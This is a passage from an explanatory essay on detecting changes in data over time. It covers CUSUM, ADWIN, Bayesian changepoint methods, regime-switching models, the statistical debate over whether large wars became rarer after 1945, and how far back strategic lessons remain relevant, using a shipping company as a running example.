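Waiting for stronger evidence before declaring a change therefore adds little delay when the shift is large. For a shift in the average, $D$ is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect, even with a detector tuned to the smaller shift.

A learner can detect a very large change without keeping a running sum. JMP compares CUSUM with a simpler chart that raises an alarm when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from the old average. The simpler chart takes 44 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 10 for CUSUM, but it is slightly faster than CUSUM for a shift of three standard deviations.

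Xie and colleagues give a much harder example, in which the average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. That was lucky, since the average delay with those settings is around 250 observations if the sum starts from zero. With a threshold half as high, CUSUM gives a false alarm at observation 112.

A delay of 60 observations lasts two months if data arrive daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second. The shipping company would notice a one-standard-deviation shift in a daily price after about ten days, but in a yearly figure after about ten years. A shift half that size would take 38 years to detect in yearly data, which is longer than the company's whole archive covers. Records of rare events, such as wars, have the same problem.

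False alarms also add up across data streams. A threshold of 5 gives one false alarm every 465 days for a single daily price. If the company watches 50 independent routes at the same threshold, it will get one about every nine days. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) surveys recent methods for watching several streams and measures them by the same two quantities, the time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a change.

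### Searching a finished record for several breaks

Economists often use a method that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998 to find breaks in a finished record. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, set out how it works. In outline:

1. Set a maximum number of breaks and a minimum length for a regime.
2. Fit a separate model to every stretch of the record that is long enough, and note its squared error.
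3. For each number of breaks, find the set of dates that gives the smallest total error.
4. Test whether the breaks reduce the error by more than chance would.

Five breaks can divide a record of 360 monthly figures in about 48 billion ways, but the record contains only 64,980 distinct stretches of consecutive months. The search is fast because the method fits each stretch once, then builds the best division of a long record from the best divisions of shorter ones.

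A test for a single break in a data series can easily miss a temporary change, so it helps to look for several breaks together. Suppose a series has nine annual freight rates, in hundreds of dollars: 10, 12, 11, 19, 21, 20, 11, 10, 12. The squared errors around a single average add up to 168. The best single break, after either the third or the sixth year, reduces this only to 127.5, because one side still mixes high and low rates. Breaks after both years reduce it to 6. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which tests the hypothesis of no breaks against that of any number up to a limit, such as five. It has almost as much power as a test that uses the correct number.

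The method is weakest at the end of the record, the part that matters most for a decision today. Most of the tests that economists use exclude breaks close to either end. If the company excludes 15 per cent at each end of its thirty-year record, it can't find a break in the past four and a half years. The estimated date of a break can also be imprecise, and some methods give a margin of error that covers the whole record. A longer record doesn't make the estimate more precise, because only the observations near a break help to date it.

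Searches of finished records are useful for studying modern AI models too, as in LLMLagBench's estimates of knowledge cutoffs.

### Cutting the window when its parts disagree

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) both detects change and chooses how much past data to keep. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast conditions change. Its window of recent data grows with each new observation. ADWIN then tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if the averages of the two differ by more than a margin.

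For values between 0 and 1, the margin in the basic version is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{p}},\qquad \frac{1}{m}=\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two parts, $n$ is their total, and $p$ is the tolerated probability of a false cut.

Suppose 8 per cent of the company's last 2,000 bookings were no-shows, and the rate then jumps to 20 per cent. With $p=0.05$, the margin after 100 new bookings is 25 percentage points, about twice the actual gap of 12. If the observed rates match the true ones, ADWIN makes the cut after about 540 new bookings. A refined version that accounts for the data's variance needs about 280. An ordinary 5 per cent test, run once at the right split, would need about 40. ADWIN's margin is wider because it checks many splits after every booking, and an ordinary test repeated that often would raise many false alarms.

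ADWIN is still used with newer models. *A Sysmon Incremental Learning System for Ransomware Analysis and Detection* (2025) uses it to monitor the data stream of a program that learns to recognize malicious software. When ADWIN detects a change, the system resets the model, which quickly removes outdated patterns but also discards whatever was still valid.

### Keeping a probability for every possible start

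A learner can also avoid a firm cut. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change point. When a new observation $x_t$ arrives, each run length $r$ either grows by one or drops to zero:

$$P(r_t=r+1)\propto P(r_{t-1}=r)\,\pi_r\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t=0)\propto \sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r)\,\pi_r\,H$$

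Here $\pi_r$ is the probability of the new observation given the data from the current run, and $H$ is the assumed chance of a change at each step. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose eight ships in a row have sailed full under one regime, and the company assumes a 10 per cent chance of a regime change after each sailing. It predicts a full ship with probability $(f+1)/(s+2)$, where $f$ of the $s$ sailings in the run were full. The predicted chance that the next ship is not full is therefore 10 per cent if the old run continues and 50 per cent if a new run, with no data yet, has begun.

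The next ship sails half empty. The old run had a probability of 0.9, so its score is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, while the score for a new run is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. Each run then keeps 90 per cent of its score, and the remaining 10 per cent goes to the possibility that another regime is about to begin. Dividing by the total of 0.14 gives the old run a probability of 58 per cent and the new one 32 per cent.

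Another ship then sails half empty. The chance of this was 2 in 11 under the old run, which has eight full sailings out of nine, and 2 in 3 under the run that began one sailing earlier. The probability of the old run becomes 26 per cent, and that of the newer run 52 per cent. The table also includes a third half-empty ship.

| When the current regime began | Before the half-empty ships | After one | After two | After three |
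|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the eight full ships | 90% | 58% | 26% | 10% |
| Just before half-empty ship 1 | 10% | 32% | 52% | 60% |
| Just before half-empty ship 2 | – | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Just before half-empty ship 3 | – | – | 10% | 8% |
| Just after half-empty ship 3 | – | – | – | 10% |

To forecast the next sailing, the company weights each run's prediction by that run's probability, so the old sailings count only in proportion to the chance that their regime continues. The chance of a full ship is now 29 per cent. Pooling all eleven sailings would give 69 per cent, and using only the last three would give 20 per cent.

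Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average signal jumps from one layer of rock to the next. The estimated change points matched the jumps well, and the forecasts became less certain just after each one, as they should with few relevant data. Adams and MacKay also applied the method to changes in the volatility of American shares from 1972 to 1975 and in the rate of British coal-mining disasters. *BLAST* (2025) adapts the same update to streams of images.

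The user must supply the chance of a change. Adams and MacKay assumed an average regime length of 250 observations for the well and the shares, and 1,000 weeks for the mines. Their method also assumes that each new regime is independent of the earlier ones, so if a market returns to the conditions of five years ago, the method has to relearn them from scratch.

### Regimes that return

*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) models an economy that switches between a few regimes, which can recur. Each regime has its own average growth rate and a fixed chance of continuing into the next quarter. An analyst can't observe the current regime, so they infer the probability of each one from the data. When Hamilton fitted the model to American output after the Second World War, the regimes resembled recessions and expansions.

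Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, reproduced Hamilton's estimates. In them, output shrinks by 0.36 per cent a quarter in a recession and grows by 1.16 per cent a quarter in an expansion. A recession has a 75 per cent chance of continuing into the next quarter and an expansion has a 90 per cent chance, so recessions last about four quarters on average and expansions about ten.

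Suppose the probability of a recession was 10 per cent last quarter, and output now falls by 0.5 per cent. Without the new output figure, the probability of a recession this quarter is $0.1\times0.755+0.9\times0.096$, or 16 per cent. A fall of that size is about ten times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, which raises the probability to 66 per cent. Another quarter like it raises the probability to 92 per cent. These calculations leave out the model's correction for recent growth.

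The model needs only two quarters because it already has an estimate of what a recession looks like. By Boldin's figures, about 37 of the 131 quarters in the sample belong to recessions. A learner that deleted old data at every change would have to estimate average growth in the new recession from only two quarters, with a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points. If it kept the data from earlier recessions, the standard error would be about 0.13 points. Because a recession lasts only about a year, a learner that starts afresh would still have only a rough estimate when the recession ended.

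This is a reason to keep old data, stored by regime, but leave them out of the current average. *Efficient data stream classification via probabilistic adaptive windows* (Bifet, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2013) takes a simpler approach and keeps some older examples in the window alongside the recent ones. Casini and Perron also report that tests for breaks become much more powerful when the analyst correctly specifies which values the regimes share.

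But the regimes in a switching model have to be real, and Boldin found Hamilton's estimates fragile. With revised data for the same years, two other sets of estimates fitted better. In both, the low-growth regime consisted of sharp falls that lasted little more than a quarter. When Boldin extended the data by just two years, to 1986, Hamilton's solution disappeared. A model with three regimes (recession, normal expansion and rapid growth) held up better. A switching model also has to assign every new quarter to one of its existing regimes, so it can misclassify unprecedented conditions as a familiar slump.

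### When old data do harm but no alarm sounds

Old data can make an estimate worse long before a test detects that conditions have changed. By the break-even rule, pooling old and new data starts to hurt when the true shift exceeds one standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. The usual 5 per cent test signals a change only when the observed difference exceeds about two standard errors.

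In the earlier example of 20 old monthly figures and two new ones, pooling them does harm when the shift exceeds 0.74, but the test detects a change only when the observed difference reaches 1.45.

| True shift, in standard errors | Squared error of pooling, relative to new data only | Chance that the 5% test signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 52% |
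| 3 | 8.3 | 85% |

When the change is 1.5 standard errors, pooling doubles the squared error, yet the test misses the change about two times in three. Detectors that check continuously keep harmful old data even longer. In the no-show example, the old bookings start to make a pooled average less accurate after about 11 new bookings, but basic ADWIN drops them only after about 540.

A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that old data still apply. Lowering the test's threshold to one standard error doesn't solve the problem, because chance alone would then set off an alarm 32 per cent of the time, and each false alarm would discard twenty good figures. A learner estimating a price does better to reduce the weight of the old data gradually as evidence against them grows. A strict threshold makes more sense for actions that are expensive to reverse, such as selling ships.

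### Inputs, errors and causes

The timing of an alarm also depends on what the detector monitors. Alarms on inputs, such as the mix of customers who ask for quotes, are quick because they don't require waiting for outcomes. But a change in the mix may be harmless, and an input alarm can miss concept shift entirely.

Alarms based on prediction errors measure the harm more directly. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) surveys many such detectors, which typically compare a model's recent accuracy with its earlier accuracy. They require the true outcomes, and *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift in Data Streams* (2023) notes that these labels are costly. The study examines a substitute, the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. ADWIN can monitor this uncertainty because it accepts any numerical series. The substitute fails if the model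 is confidently wrong, as Llama 3.1 was about the legal limit for lead.

For daily prices, the company learns within a day whether a customer accepted a quote, so prediction errors are a good way to detect change. Errors in strategic forecasts appear much later. Suppose the company forecasts once a year how many customers it will keep for five years. The first error caused by a change appears five years later. If the detector needs ten outcomes, it raises an alarm about fifteen years after the change.

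The earliest warning of a strategic change usually comes from its causes. Suppose a rival orders fast ships for one of the company's routes, for delivery in two years. The company can see the order at once, but the mix of booking requests changes only when the ships arrive, and errors in the five-year forecasts appear later still. A company that watches shipyard orders, canal works and trade rules could reconsider its own ship purchases before its booking data show anything unusual, and it may not need a statistical test to recognize a single clear event.

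This ranking is inferred from the order of events, not from experiments, and it holds only for causes that somebody has thought to watch. Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams can supply a list of such causes. Many events on the list will turn out not to matter, since a rival can cancel an order or move its ships to another route. A cause that nobody listed will show up only in the inputs or the errors, so the company needs to monitor those too, even though they reveal a change later.

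## Can a change be detected from only a few dozen events?

The detectors described so far need a steady supply of observations. Wars, financial crises and deep slumps happen only a few times in a generation, yet governments and boards base lasting rules on them. The best-studied record of such rare events is that of wars, and researchers disagree about whether the world became more peaceful after 1945 or has only been lucky.

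### How long a quiet spell must last

Suppose events arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the chance of a new one doesn't depend on how long ago the last one came. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of no event in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{no event})=e^{-\lambda T}$$

This probability falls below 5 per cent when $\lambda T$ exceeds about 3. By the usual standard, a quiet spell is therefore surprising only if it lasts about three times as long as the average gap between events, or 60 years for an event that comes every 20 years on average. The shipping company, with four slumps in thirty years, would need more than 22 years without a slump to have such evidence that slumps had become rarer.

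Even this standard is too easy to meet if someone notices a quiet spell first and then tests it. If events come every 20 years on average, a 200-year record has a 37 per cent chance of containing at least one 60-year quiet spell.

### A model in which nothing changes

In the 1940s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars between states begin at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a fixed distribution. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), which presents results Clauset first published in 2018, tests this model on 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Both the timing and the sizes of the wars were statistically indistinguishable from random draws under Richardson's model.

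The sizes of wars follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a war with $x$ deaths is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Clauset estimated $\alpha$ at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 deaths. At that value, about 30 per cent of the wars that reach any given size above the threshold go on to reach ten times that size. Because $\alpha$ is below 2, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average over any real period depends mainly on whether that period included a very large war.

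Clauset illustrates this with people's heights. If American heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people, even though heights weren't changing. In the same way, decades of small wars can occur by chance between very large ones. Clauset's model produces a war at least as deadly as the Second World War every 161 years on average. By the quiet-spell rule, a gap between such wars would become surprising only after about 480 years.

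Clauset therefore studied a more common event, wars in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping each war's date and drawing its size at random from the historical sizes. In 62 per cent of these histories, some period at least as long as the postwar one had five or fewer large wars. If large wars continue at their postwar pace, the postwar pattern will take about 100 years from 2003 to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner.

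The 62 per cent figure counts quiet spells anywhere in the record. The postwar years look more unusual when tested alone. At the rate of 1823 to 1939, about ten large wars would have begun from 1940 to 2003, and the chance of five or fewer is 5 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier rate raises this to about 10 per cent. But people singled out the period because it was quiet, and it followed 26 years with ten large wars, so testing it alone exaggerates the evidence for a change.

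### Analyses that look for a date

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, examined the same database and concluded that the sizes of wars had not been so constant. They modelled all 95 wars, not only the largest, and looked for when the distribution of sizes changed. The most likely date was 1950, when the Korean War began.

The evidence is strongest for fairly large wars. Hjort (2023), in *War, Peace .. and the Long Peace*, reports a significant fall in the upper quartile, the size that a quarter of wars exceed. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would have a 2.2% chance of occurring (p = 0.022). The fall in the median was not significant. His talk covers 97 wars up to 2023 and still puts the most likely change at 1950.

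In her doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales*, Cunen (2018) explains how Clauset and her own group could reach different conclusions from the same wars. Clauset asked whether an unchanging process could plausibly have produced the record. Her group's method assumes that exactly one abrupt change occurred and estimates when, so it gives a date even if nothing changed. The two results are compatible because a model with a change can fit the record somewhat better even when an unchanging process could plausibly have produced it. Cunen recommends estimating the size of the change as well as its date, and writes that her group should perhaps have begun with a general test for any change.

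The date also depends on which wars the analyst includes. In an earlier article for the University of Oslo, Hjort used only the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold, and the most likely date was February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. He estimated $\alpha$ at 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. By these estimates, the share of these wars reaching ten times the threshold fell from about 35 per cent to 12 per cent.

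The p-value for that difference was 0.007, but Hjort had picked the date at which the two groups differed most, which makes the p-value too low. A general test for change did not reject a constant distribution. A version tuned to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06.

*Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) allows for any number of changes and uses two databases that include civil wars as well as wars between states. Many standard methods look for a change in the average or the variance, which a few huge wars can dominate, so the paper uses a method that compares whole distributions and gives extra weight to the tail. It finds changes in the early to mid-19th century, on either side of the World Wars, and around the end of the Cold War. A later paper by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, *After the Hemoclysm*, gives the main dates as 1910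 and 1950, with weaker evidence for the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s.

If there were several changes, comparing all the years before 1945 with all the years after it can mislead. The years from 1910 to 1950 would then be an exceptionally violent period, and the decline after them might be partly a return to earlier conditions. That depends on how violent the 19th century was, and the databases differ on this.

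### Which wars, and deaths relative to what?

The Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes a 19th-century war only if Britain or France recognized the combatants as states. According to Spagat and colleagues, it therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also omits the American Civil War and China's Taiping rebellion, which may have killed tens of millions of people, mostly outside battle. The Napoleonic Wars are missing too because they ended before the list begins.

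Spagat and colleagues used a newer database, Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and doesn't require the combatants to be states. The choice of database reverses the long-run trend. Wars began about half as often in the 19th century as after 1950 in the older list, but nearly twice as often in Project Mars.

The table compares the number of Project Mars wars that began from 1951 to 2011 with the number expected if the rate from 1800 to 1950 had continued. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts.

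| Soldiers killed in the war | Wars, 1800–1950 | Expected, 1951–2011 | Actual, 1951–2011 | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 203 | 82 | 49 | under 0.01% |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 98 | 40 | 28 | 3% |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 62% |

The evidence that conventional wars became less frequent is very strong, but it comes mainly from the smaller ones. Wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed were as frequent after 1950 as over the previous century and a half. Their underlying rate may still have changed, because a change would be hard to detect from so few events. Only a complete absence of such wars after 1950 would have been statistically significant, and even if their rate had halved, the chance of seeing none would have been only 13 per cent. Spagat and colleagues found that even for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30 per cent slowdown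 more than half the time.

The results also depend on whether researchers divide deaths by world population. According to Spagat and colleagues, Spagat and van Weezel had earlier found a shift towards smaller wars after 1950 only when they measured deaths per 100,000 people in the world. In an example reproduced by the website HumanProgress, wars that killed more than 45 people per 100,000 were much less common after 1950. That threshold corresponds to about 570,000 deaths in 1850 and 2.7 million in 2000, so a war that killed one million people would count as large in 1850 but not in 2000.

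Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent. He argues that dividing by the world's population nearly always makes violence appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. Spagat and colleagues reply that deaths per person measure the risk to a random individual, just as a murder rate does. The adjusted figure suits questions about personal risk, but a government planning hospitals or ammunition needs the absolute number.

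Even a five-year difference in the chosen date can matter. These studies assign each war to the year it began, so the Korean War, with more than 540,000 battle deaths in Project Mars, falls in the violent earlier period if the break comes after 1950 and in the peaceful later period if it comes at 1945.

Recent wars have not settled the dispute. In March 2023, Spagat and colleagues judged that the war in Ukraine was almost certainly already in the largest quarter of wars. They calculated that the slowdown in wars of that size would become statistically significant by 2031 only if no more than three began in the twenty years from 2012. Five had begun in the previous twenty years.

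### A steady rate with changing causes

If the rate of large wars really has been constant, it is hard to explain why, because the number of states, the world's population, trade and weapons have all changed enormously since 1823. Clauset calls the apparent stability a mystery. He suggests that changes in the risk of war in different regions may have cancelled out, leaving the global total about the same. Europe became more peaceful after 1945, while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

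In *Theme and Variations*, Jenke and Gelpi (2017) tested whether the causes of conflict stayed the same across the 19th and 20th centuries. They fitted a statistical model to one part of the data and checked its predictions on another (out-of-sample validation). If the causes are constant, a model fitted to one era should also predict conflict well in other eras. They found that the causes changed substantially between eras, and they warn particularly against generalizing from the Cold War.

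This result is compatible with Clauset's, because the causes of war can change while the rate of war stays constant. An insurer estimating how often large wars occur anywhere might reasonably use the whole record since 1823. A government asking whether an alliance will deter a particular neighbour needs to know what causes war now, and Cold War evidence may mislead it even if the global rate has never changed.

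Historical evidence about causes can also support the case for a change when the counts leave it uncertain. Spagat and colleagues argue that the great powers learned from the Korean War how dangerous it was to overturn the status quo by force, and that American leaders came to take the idea of limited war seriously because of it. This is a plausible reason for a change around 1950. But they looked for historical support after statistical studies had already pointed to that year, and a historian could probably find a turning point near many other dates.

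### Deciding without a settled answer

A decision-maker doesn't have to treat the old rate as unchanged until a test rejects it. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that a certain kind of crisis still comes every 20 years on average, or that reforms have lengthened the average gap to 40 years. Each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the slower rate by

$$e^{1/20-1/40}\approx 1.025$$

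| Quiet years since the reforms | Probability of the slower rate | Chance of a crisis in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% |
| 30 | 68% | 28% |
| 60 | 82% | 25% |

The test described earlier gives no signal until year 60, but by year 30 the government has a reason to lean towards the slower rate. Its forecast changes much less than its opinion of the reforms. Even if it were certain of the slower rate, the chance of a crisis in the next decade would still be 22 per cent.

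Often the two rates lead to the same decision. In this example, the chance of a crisis within ten years is 39 per cent at the old rate and 22 per cent at the new one. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance exceeds 15 per cent, the government should take it at either rate. It needs to know which rate is right only if the threshold lies between 22 and 39 per cent.

Another method is to combine the two histories and count each old year as only a fraction $w$ of a recent one. For all wars in Project Mars, the estimated rate is then

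$$\frac{203w+49}{151w+61}$$

This gives 0.80 wars a year if the old data are ignored, 1.01 if each old year counts for a quarter, and 1.19 if all years count equally. For wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed, the same method gives one every 15 years whatever the weight, because the rates in the two periods were almost identical. The choice of weight therefore doesn't matter for these largest wars, but the estimate is still uncertain because there were only 14 of them.

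Spagat and colleagues used a more formal version of this approach. They started with an uncertain estimate centred on the rate of wars before 1950 and updated it with the later data. For wars of all sizes, this gave a 91 per cent probability that the rate had fallen. When they started from the rate between 1900 and 1950, the probability was 79 per cent. For wars with more than about 30,000 soldiers killed, the result was ambiguous and sometimes pointed slightly against a decline. They expect the next few decades to resemble 1951–2011 more than 1800–1950, but say a large change in the world could reverse the slowdown.

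The weak evidence for a decline in large wars also does not justify abandoning policies meant to prevent them. Clauset concludes that postwar efforts have not yet changed the statistics enough to show whether they work. Large wars are so rare that an effective policy and an ineffective one could produce nearly the same record for decades, so a government has to judge such policies partly by other evidence.

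Some of that evidence can come from within the events. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how the intensity of fighting varied within civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. They found that wars become very large mainly by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting a long time. A government that can't tell whether large wars have become rarer can still study how smaller wars grow and watch for the same signs in current ones. The shipping company could also examine freight rates month by month within its four slumps. That would give it many more observations of how a slump deepens, but they would still come from only four slumps.

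## Does the relevant past reach further back for strategy than for tactics?

The shipping company's board has only four slumps in its records, so it might turn to much older history, hoping that strategy changes less than tactics do. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz took a similar view in *On War*, a treatise from the 1820s. He thought a commander could learn almost nothing about the details of fighting from very old wars, but that a few ancient campaigns still deserved study.

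### Clausewitz's cutoff

For matters of detail, Clausewitz went back only as far as the War of the Austrian Succession, which began in 1740, because armies since then had used weapons fairly similar to those of his own day. In the War of the Spanish Succession, which ended in 1714, firearms were much less developed and cavalry was still the most important arm. The past he considered relevant for details therefore covered less than ninety years, and he called the wars of the ancient world the most useless of all.

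Yet Clausewitz made an exception for Rome's war against Hannibal, fought about 2,000 years earlier. While Hannibal's army was still in Italy, the Romans attacked Carthage's possessions in Spain and Africa. Clausewitz considered this indirect defence very instructive.

He argued that old examples lose value because records lose their details over time, like "a worn-out or darkened picture", and because the methods of war change. He also seems to have thought that general relations between states and armies persist, which would explain why some old examples keep their value, but he mostly left this implied. He wrote that these relations are well enough known in Rome's case, which is a point about the surviving record. He added that remote examples become less useful as a question moves from general relations to particulars.

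The loss of detail could explain much of this pattern even if strategy were no more stable than tactics. If histories of an ancient war record where the armies went but not how the units fought, readers will find mostly strategic lessons in them. Clausewitz also warned that the surviving main features take on "undue proportions". A campaign may seem to have succeeded because of its grand plan when the real cause was an unrecorded supply problem.

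Another of his exceptions concerns tactics. He wrote that the battles of the Swiss against the Austrians and Burgundians were the first to show that good infantry could beat the best cavalry, although little was known about how the two sides had fought. In all of his exceptions, the lesson requires few details.

How old an example can be also depends on what it is used to prove. According to Clausewitz, a single undoubted fact is usually enough to show that something is possible, but supporting a general rule requires a close analysis of how the result came about. The Roman case can show that a state under invasion can defend itself by attacking elsewhere, but not how often this works. If freight rates once stayed below the cost of running a ship for several years, the board knows that this can happen, however old the record. To estimate how likely it is now, the board needs comparable cases.

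### A longer window without more stability

The best window can be longer for strategy than for tactics just because strategic events are rarer. As before, the best window under steady drift is $w=(2\sigma^2/(r\delta^2))^{1/3}$, for $r$ events a year, drift $\delta$ and noise $\sigma$. The table sets $\sigma$ to 1 and varies $r$ and $\delta$. In the policy row, $r$ is the company's rate of four slumps in thirty years.

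| Level and assumed drift | Events a year | Drift a year | Best window (years) | Events in the window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 585 | 0.05 |
| Strategy, same drift | 1 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Strategy, ten times slower | 1 | 0.01 | 27 | 27 | 0.2 |
| Strategy, ten times faster | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Policy, same drift as tactics | 0.13 | 0.1 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

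If strategic and tactical conditions drift at the same rate, the strategist should look back ten times as far as the tactician, and will still make errors ten times as large. Even if strategic conditions drifted ten times faster, the strategist's best window would be about twice the tactician's, so a long window doesn't prove that strategic conditions are stable. The two windows would be equal only if strategic conditions drifted about 32 times faster.

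How far back to look depends on how many newer records are available, not only on how long a record stays accurate. With a drift of 0.1 a year, a five-year-old record is off by 0.5 for both tactics and strategy. The tactician can discard it because there are hundreds of newer ones, but the strategist has few newer records and must accept the error.

If strategic drift is ten times slower, the best window grows from 5.8 years to 27. The scarcity of strategic events makes the window 10 times as long as the tactical one, and the slower drift makes it another 4.6 times as long. The company would need evidence of the slower drift to use the longer window safely, and one event a year provides little. For policy, the best window at the slower drift would be 53 years, longer than the company's whole archive.

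It might seem that a decision with effects far into the future should rest on a record reaching equally far into the past. The formula doesn't support this. Suppose the company buys a ship that will sail for $H$ years, so it needs to estimate average conditions over those years rather than today's. If the drift continues in the same direction, an average of the past $w$ years is off by $\delta(w+H)/2$, and the best window satisfies

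$$w^2(w+H)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{r\delta^2}$$

For one event a year, a drift of 0.1 and a ship that lasts twenty years, the best window shrinks from 5.8 years to about 3. The typical error rises from 0.5 to 1.3, mostly because of future changes. If those changes are equally likely to go either way, the ship's long life doesn't change the best window but still increases the error. In both cases, the company has more reason to choose ships it can sell or move to another route than to look for older data.

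### Changes that affect few mechanisms

Research on machine learning offers a separate reason to expect some knowledge to last. A causal mechanism is the process by which something depends on its direct causes, as a ship's fuel use depends on its speed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf and colleagues, 2021) sets out the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis that small changes in conditions usually alter only a few mechanisms and leave the others intact.

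One of its examples is the link between altitude and temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude has nearly the same effect on temperature in both countries, so a model that predicts temperature from altitude in one country can be used in the other. This doesn't work for a model that predicts altitude from temperature, because its predictions also depend on the mix of altitudes, which differs between the two countries.

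The same thing can happen over time. Suppose a ship burns a lot of fuel on 90 per cent of the days when it sails fast and on 20 per cent of the days when it sails slowly. Before a slump it sails fast on half of all days, and afterwards on one day in five. In the causal description, which runs from speed to fuel, only the share of fast days has changed. An analyst who works backwards from fuel to speed finds two changes. Heavy-fuel days fall from 55 to 34 per cent of all days, and the share of those heavy-fuel days that were fast falls from 82 to 53 per cent.

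*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that, for any pair of variables where one causes the other, a change in either part of the causal description changes both parts of the reversed description, barring exact coincidences.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) explains why changes might be sparse. People act at a particular place and time, so an action can directly affect only a few high-level variables, and any other changes follow from those. People can also often explain a change in one sentence, such as "the canal has closed". Goyal and Bengio conclude that a learner should have at least two speeds, learning the stable parts of the world slowly from a lot of data and the changing parts quickly.

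Even when change is sparse, strategy can be less stable than tactics, because a strategic plan can depend on more mechanisms. Suppose each mechanism has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing in a year, and so a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years unchanged. If a pricing rule depends on two mechanisms, the chance that both last ten years is 36 per cent. A plan for a new route might depend on ten, including demand at each port, rival services, fuel costs and canal tolls. The chance that all ten last is 0.6 per cent, so the old plan as a whole is almost certainly out of date. On average, though, six of its ten parts still hold, and the company can reuse them if it can find out which ones.

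Some of the theory even suggests that broad concepts are less stable. Goyal and Bengio note that the features computed in the early stages of human vision seem to stay very stable throughout life, while people keep learning new high-level categories. Perry and colleagues imagine a scale from microscopic physical laws, where no mechanism changes, to very simplified sets of variables, where every mechanism changes because so many causes are left out. Somewhere between these extremes, they expect only a few mechanisms to change. A strategist who reduces a market to "demand" and "competition" may be near the end of the scale where every mechanism changes.

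### Tests of sparse change

The idea that change is sparse, affecting only a few mechanisms at a time, is hard to test because most methods that look for sparse change also assume it. Perry and colleagues built a method that compares environments in pairs and selects the causal diagram with the fewest changed mechanisms. In simulations, it recovered the whole diagram when it had enough environments, but recovery was slower when changes were very rare or very common. On measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, its results mostly matched the accepted network. These results show that sparse changes help identify the causal diagram when they occur, but Perry and colleagues call sparsity a hypothesis about causal systems, "not a fact".

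In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse change in 85,851 responses to the World Values Survey, treating each country as a separate environment. Their model reduced 37 questions to three underlying factors, which they interpreted as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. It then estimated which mechanisms differed between each country and a common baseline.

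The researchers found only "mild sparsity", although they had built a preference for few changes into the model. Many of the changes were small, so fewer were important than the raw count suggests. The count is also uncertain, because the method misjudged about a quarter of the possible changes in simulations with known answers. The study compares countries rather than periods, so it gives only indirect evidence about how long social knowledge lasts.

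Unrecorded causes make changes even harder to count. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes real changes in a mechanism from apparent ones, which can arise when an unrecorded cause changes. For example, customers may seem to respond differently to a company's prices because a rival has offered a discount that the company never recorded. An archive that omits many causes will therefore make the world look less stable than it is.

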